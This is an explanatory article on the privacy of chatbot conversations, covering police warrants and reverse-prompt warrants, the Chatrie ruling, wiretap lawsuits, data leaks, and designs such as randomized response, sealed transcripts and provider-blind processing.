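American police normally ask a judge for a warrant to read a suspect's chats. The Fourth Amendment requires *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and *particularity*, meaning a specific description of what the police may search. When police seek an ordinary warrant, they already know whose account they want. The FBI used such a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok from xAI, according to Pfefferkorn. She notes that OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses what users wrote,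 while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to get.

Government requests for user data are still rare but are growing fast. OpenAI received 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024, 75 in the second half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 146 in the first half of 2026. Including requests for account details and emergency requests, the total rose from 71 to 794 in those eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests.

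OpenAI sent the US clearinghouse 126,597 reports of apparent child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received.

### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

Police who have a prompt but no suspect can use a *reverse-prompt warrant* to require the provider to identify whoever typed it. Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, obtained the first publicly known example in September 2025. The agency was looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material.

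According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the administrator had told an undercover agent about some unrelated exchanges with ChatGPT. The administrator shared the prompt "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?" and some of ChatGPT's answers. The warrant described the user by that prompt, its approximate date and the answers, and ordered OpenAI to hand over names, IP addresses and other identifying details. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect.

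In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow because it covered only an account that had received those particular long answers. Several people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but they are very unlikely to get the same few hundred words, so the answers could identify the account. However, individualized output also makes a false answer about someone very hard to find.

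A warrant based on a prompt alone could be much broader. Suppose police investigating a poisoning demanded the name of everyone in a city who had asked a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is fatal. They might find the poisoner, along with nurses, worried parents, crime writers and people thinking about suicide. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so people thinking about suicide could easily be the largest group.

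Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list many. OpenAI's policy requires officials to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they want, but she asks how the company would apply this to a prompt that several people typed. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying, and publish how many bulk orders they receive. OpenAI's published totals do not separate reverse warrants from ordinary ones, so readers cannot tell whether the company has received a second reverse warrant.

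### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

The government can also argue that it does not need a warrant, because everything a user types into a chatbot goes to a company. Under the *third-party doctrine*, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

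The Court weakened this argument on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to produce location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 devices, then more data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining his data was a search, even though it covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

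The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid, and did not ban such warrants in general. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge.

*Chatrie* should help chatbot users, but it doesn't settle the law on chat histories. Kagan compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. A chat history fits that description at least as well. According to an article on Best Lawyers, however, the decision concerns location data, so lawyers can use its reasoning but not its holding.

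Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the protection depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the user wanted the company to see or use it. The government could therefore argue that chatbot users have a weaker claim to protection than phone users, because they send their words to the provider so that its system will use them, while phone users are indifferent to what Google learns. That argument seems weak, since someone who wants an answer from software is not asking an employee to read the question. But providers' terms usually let employees read it, and Judge Jed Rakoff relied on such terms when he denied Bradley Heppner confidentiality for his chats with Claude.

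The nearest precedents concern search engines. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Pennsylvania police investigating a sexual assault asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address beforehand. According to Kerr (2025), three of the state supreme court's seven justices found no constitutional protection for search terms, and a fourth said she would agree if she had to decide. Six months later, the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, which casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

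Even if prompts are protected, courts must still decide what a valid reverse warrant requires. The strictest test that Laperruque and Ringrose describe is probable cause to suspect everyone whose data the police collect. The Sherlock Holmes warrant might pass that test, but the painkiller warrant would fail. At the oral argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser test, which would require only that everyone in the area be a possible suspect or witness. This test makes more sense for a bank robbery than for chatbot prompts, because people near the bank may have seen the robber, while asking ChatGPT about painkillers doesn't make someone a witness.

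Some judges already reject broad warrants for phone location data. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that geofence warrants are unconstitutional. Cushing (2026) reports in *3rd party doctrine* that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi also upheld the rejection of warrants for "cell tower dumps", which cover every phone that connected to a particular tower.

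Google received 982 geofence warrants for its Location History in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, it moved the data from its servers to users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This change protected users more completely than seven years of litigation over Chatrie's phone did.

### Lawsuits over who else is listening

Users can also sue if a provider lets another company receive their chats. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from 1967, allows damages of $5,000 per violation. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) counted two chatbot wiretap cases in 2021 and 30 in 2025. The defendants were businesses, such as insurers and dental practices, that had put chatbots on their websites, not the companies that built the chatbots.

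A company generally cannot eavesdrop on a conversation in which it takes part, so many of these cases depend on whether the chatbot's supplier is an outsider. Some judges treat the supplier as an extension of the business, like a tape recorder. In a 2025 case about an AI system that took pizza orders, Judge Susan Illston instead asked whether the supplier was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). She let the case proceed, and Judge Eumi Lee did the same in a suit against the transcription service Otter.ai. Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026) treats Lee's ruling as an early clue for suits over ChatGPT and Grok.

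One such suit, *Couture v. OpenAI*, alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' conversation topics and email addresses to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*. In an August 2026 privacy case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented by accepting terms stating that her prompts might go to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports.

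Plaintiffs have lost some of these cases early. Tech Policy Press' *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* describes a dismissed suit that accused the AI search company Perplexity of sharing chats with Meta. A judge also dismissed claims that Google had used Gemini to track people's emails and chats. The plaintiffs gave too little detail about what data it accessed, but they may try again (Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) describes judges as "all over the map" on applying California's 1967 wiretap law to the internet.

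These cases matter for safety monitoring because a provider that sends flagged chats to outside reviewers also lets another company receive them. Under Illston's test, the safest choice would be reviewers who have no way to reuse what they read.

### What a breach exposes

Christakis lists several ways chatbot conversations have already leaked, including open databases, sharing features, trackers and stolen credentials. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet with more than a million log entries, some of them chat histories. That August, *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Users had pressed a "share" button, apparently without realizing that search engines could find the shared conversations.

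Neither leak involved safety monitoring, but a theft from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, suggests how a thief could use conversations about mental health. The thief stole the records of about 33,000 patients and in 2020 sent many of them ransom demands, threatening to publish their therapy notes. A heavy chatbot user may disclose as much in a few months as those patients told Vastaamo over years of treatment.

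Monitoring adds risks by giving more employees and contractors access to conversations. A classifier's labels would also help a blackmailer find the most vulnerable people among millions of users. The first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* found that safety scores may be kept for seven years, longer than many of the conversations they describe. Laws that require companies to tell people about a breach apply only after the data has been exposed.

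### What people expect, and what they tell a chatbot

In February 2026, Christakis compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have humans read conversations, but only Gemini warns users about this in the chat interface. Reviewers' copies can remain for up to three years after a user deletes the original.

Many users do not seem to know this. In a study that Christakis cites, Julia Ive and colleagues coded participants' responses and judged that 76 percent lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. The figure depends on what the researchers considered basic, but it suggests that the consent OpenAI cites in its defence is often uninformed. Even participants who understood the risks did not always protect themselves.

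In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined public ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection and found personally identifying information in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests. Users may not have realized they were revealing anything in these requests. They had agreed to have their conversations published, and users who have not may well reveal more.

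There is much less evidence on whether monitoring deters people from seeking help. EFF asserts that users would hold back without privacy protections, but gives no data. In the closest experiment, from 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 adults talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed a computer was running the interview were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was controlling it. In a 2016 study of Wikipedia, Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related articles fell by about 20 percent after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government.

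Neither study involved suicidal people deciding what to tell a chatbot, and Griffin Edwards's work on therapists' duty to warn concerned violence. Some people would probably say less if they knew an employee might read their words, but these studies are not enough to estimate the size of the effect. Others may want somebody to notice. A provider could learn more by showing a clear notice about human review to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how often each group mentions suicide, although fewer mentions in the group shown the notice would not reveal whether people who stayed silent had found help elsewhere.

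### Seven ways to reduce the exposure

Providers can improve users' privacy by giving up some of their own ability to see conversations. The table compares each of seven designs separately with ordinary storage.

| Design | Who can read the chat | Who can prove what was said | Who can spot a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | User, provider, and anyone who compels or hacks the provider | User and provider | Provider |
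| Short retention | The same people, until deletion | User with a saved copy; provider until deletion | Provider, in recent chats |
| Deletion with a hold | The same people, for longer if there is a hold | User and provider, if someone asks in time | Provider, in recent and held chats |
| Aggregate monitoring | Analysts see only group descriptions, but the originals may remain | Nobody, from the descriptions alone | Provider, if the harm is common enough |
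| Checks on the user's device | User, and the provider if it also stores the chat | User, if the device saves a copy | Provider, from anonymous counts |
| Sealed transcript held by the user | User, if the provider deletes its copy | User, or anyone with the sealed file | Nobody, unless users pool their files |
| Independent custodian | Custodian, or whoever holds the keys | Anyone who gets a court order | Custodian, if its rules allow searches |
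| Provider-blind processing | User | Nobody, if the chat disappears | Nobody, unless the system exports counts |

### Deleting sooner

A service with a billion conversations a day would hold 30 billion if it kept each one for 30 days, and more than a trillion if it kept them for three years. A thief who copied everything would get about 36 times as much under the longer limit. But many people like having their old chats, so short limits often apply only to chats they delete or mark as temporary. A court can also suspend deletion, as Magistrate Judge Ona Wang did in the *New York Times* case.

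In a system with a hold, the provider deletes conversations on schedule unless somebody reports a harm, in which case it keeps a copy. Reporting a harm should not give anyone access to that copy, because an abusive husband could otherwise invent a harm to read his wife's chats. A judge can decide later who may see it. Other users lose very little privacy, but a report made after the deletion date comes too late to save the conversation.

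Aggregate monitoring, such as Anthropic's Clio, can work alongside quick deletion. A provider could summarize each week's conversations in groups, delete the originals on schedule and keep the summaries for years. The provider would still have evidence of common problems, but no individual could use the summaries to prove what a chatbot told them.

### Checks on the user's phone

A phone has to display both sides of a conversation, so a small classifier on the phone can read them without sending them anywhere. If it detects signs of suicidal thinking, it can show a hotline or suggest calling a friend. Apple already warns children about nude images in messages with software that runs on the device and doesn't notify Apple.

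The phone can also help measure a problem without reliably revealing whether its owner has it. In a method called *randomized response*, each phone in effect tosses a coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether its classifier flagged a conversation that week. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. One "yes" proves little about that user. About 25 percent of phones will answer "yes" by chance, so the provider estimates the true percentage by subtracting 25 from the percentage of "yes" answers and doubling the result.

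If the true rate is 0.15 percent, about 25.075 percent of phones should answer "yes". With a million phones, the margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. With 100 million, it falls to about 0.017 points, which is enough to detect a doubling of the rate after a new model is released. Large providers can therefore get useful totals this way, but small ones mostly cannot. If the same phones answered every week, their responses would gradually reveal individual users' true answers, so the system would have to limit repeated reports.

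The classifier would probably still miss a false accusation against a dentist. A government could also use it for surveillance, for example by demanding that it look for plans to protest. Critics raised a similar concern in 2021, when Apple announced that it would check photos on iPhones for known child abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud service. Apple abandoned the plan after they warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

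### A transcript with a seal

A provider could give users proof of a conversation and then delete its own copy. Its software would run the transcript through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of characters that changes if even one word of the text does. The provider would sign the string, the time and the model version with a secret digital key. The user would keep the transcript and the signature, and anyone with the matching public key could check that nobody had altered the text.

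To guard against selective quotation, the seal on each message can include the seal on the previous one, so that removing a message from the middle leaves a detectable gap. Leaving off the end is harder to detect unless the provider records the final message number. These checks would matter in a case like the Raines', where OpenAI accuses the parents of quoting their son's chats selectively.

The signature could also cover a hash of the hidden instructions. The provider would not have to publish those instructions, but if a court later demanded them and the provider substituted a more flattering version, the hash would not match.

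Many mail servers already sign outgoing emails in a similar way to help block forgeries, and journalists have used the signatures to authenticate leaked emails. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that these signatures are a privacy problem because a thief can use them to prove that stolen emails are real. A sealed transcript has the same drawback, though a thief who breaks into one phone gets only one person's chats. The seal also shows only what the chatbot wrote, not whether the answer was false or caused a death.

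### An independent custodian

The provider could instead encrypt each log, send it to an outside custodian and delete its own copy. To prevent the custodian from browsing the logs, the provider could split the decryption key among itself, the custodian and a court, so that reading a log would require, say, two of the three to agree. A victim would have to persuade a judge, without having to trust the company they were suing to preserve the evidence.

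This design is the most useful for someone who has no transcript, because the custodian could search for a name under a court order. It is also the most dangerous if it fails, because everyone's conversations still exist. Cryptographers made a similar objection to the Clipper chip, part of a 1993 US government plan to hold spare keys to encrypted phone calls. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. A custodian of chatbot logs would also be an obvious target for police warrants, and it would need rules at least as strict as the provider's.

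### When the provider cannot read the chat

*Provider-blind processing* goes furthest. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for its AI assistant on WhatsApp in which Meta says that even it cannot see the conversation, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). The model still runs on a server, but inside a secure environment that isolates its memory from the people who operate the machine. Systems of this kind typically work as follows:

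1. The user's phone asks the server which software it is running, and the server's chip signs the answer.
2. The phone compares this answer with a published record of approved software, and refuses to continue if they do not match.
3. The phone encrypts the message so that only the secure environment can decrypt it.
4. The model writes its answer inside the environment, which encrypts the answer for the phone and erases its working copy.

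WhatsApp can see that someone opened Incognito Chat but cannot see the prompts or answers, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Christakis calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality enforced by design, though Apple has used a similar system for its own AI features since 2024. He earlier proposed a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health and wellbeing, with no training, no advertising and very little human access.

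Users still have to trust the hardware and the people who check the software. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that questions about verification remain. In October 2025, university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secrets from this type of hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which would stop most hackers but not a dishonest provider.

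If the design works, a provider has no chats to leak, sell or hand to the police, and it could not comply with a reverse-prompt warrant. But it also cannot see when a conversation is harmful. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinize an AI system in these circumstances. Software inside the secure environment can still show a suicidal user a hotline, and researchers can still use test accounts, but nobody at Meta will know if the chatbot fails a real user. Christakis's Sealed Mode has the same problem more acutely, because people in crisis would be hurt most by a leak but may also benefit most if somebody noticed they were in trouble.

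Being unable to read users' conversations could also protect the company legally. If a duty to report begins only when an employee reads a threat, it would never apply, because no employee could read one. The families could still sue over design defects, but they would have less evidence.

### Proving one harm without exposing everyone

Incognito Chat is currently a poor choice for anyone who may later need evidence, because a user harmed in a conversation would have a screenshot at best. According to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*, Meta does not store these conversations on its servers, and the user's account has no record of them after the session ends.

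With provider-blind processing, the secure environment could sign each transcript and give the user a sealed copy before erasing its own. Parents who found the transcript on their child's phone could prove what the chatbot wrote, and nobody would have to store or search other families' conversations. The phone could also report randomized counts, so that a provider or regulator would notice if many users had similar trouble. None of this needs a scientific discovery, but parents without the phone's passcode would need a way to recover the transcript.

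The combination does little for someone harmed by another person's chat. Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother could not have obtained a transcript that only he held, and he could have deleted it. Maria Lindqvist, the invented dentist, would not know which strangers to ask for their transcripts. Once she complained, a filter inside the secure environment could block the accusation and count the blocks, but it could not identify the fifty people who had already read the accusation.

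If fifty conversations mention a woman by name, a custodian could find them by searching for her name, and a judge would need to see only those fifty. But the search is possible only if the custodian already holds the conversations of millions of people who have never heard of her.
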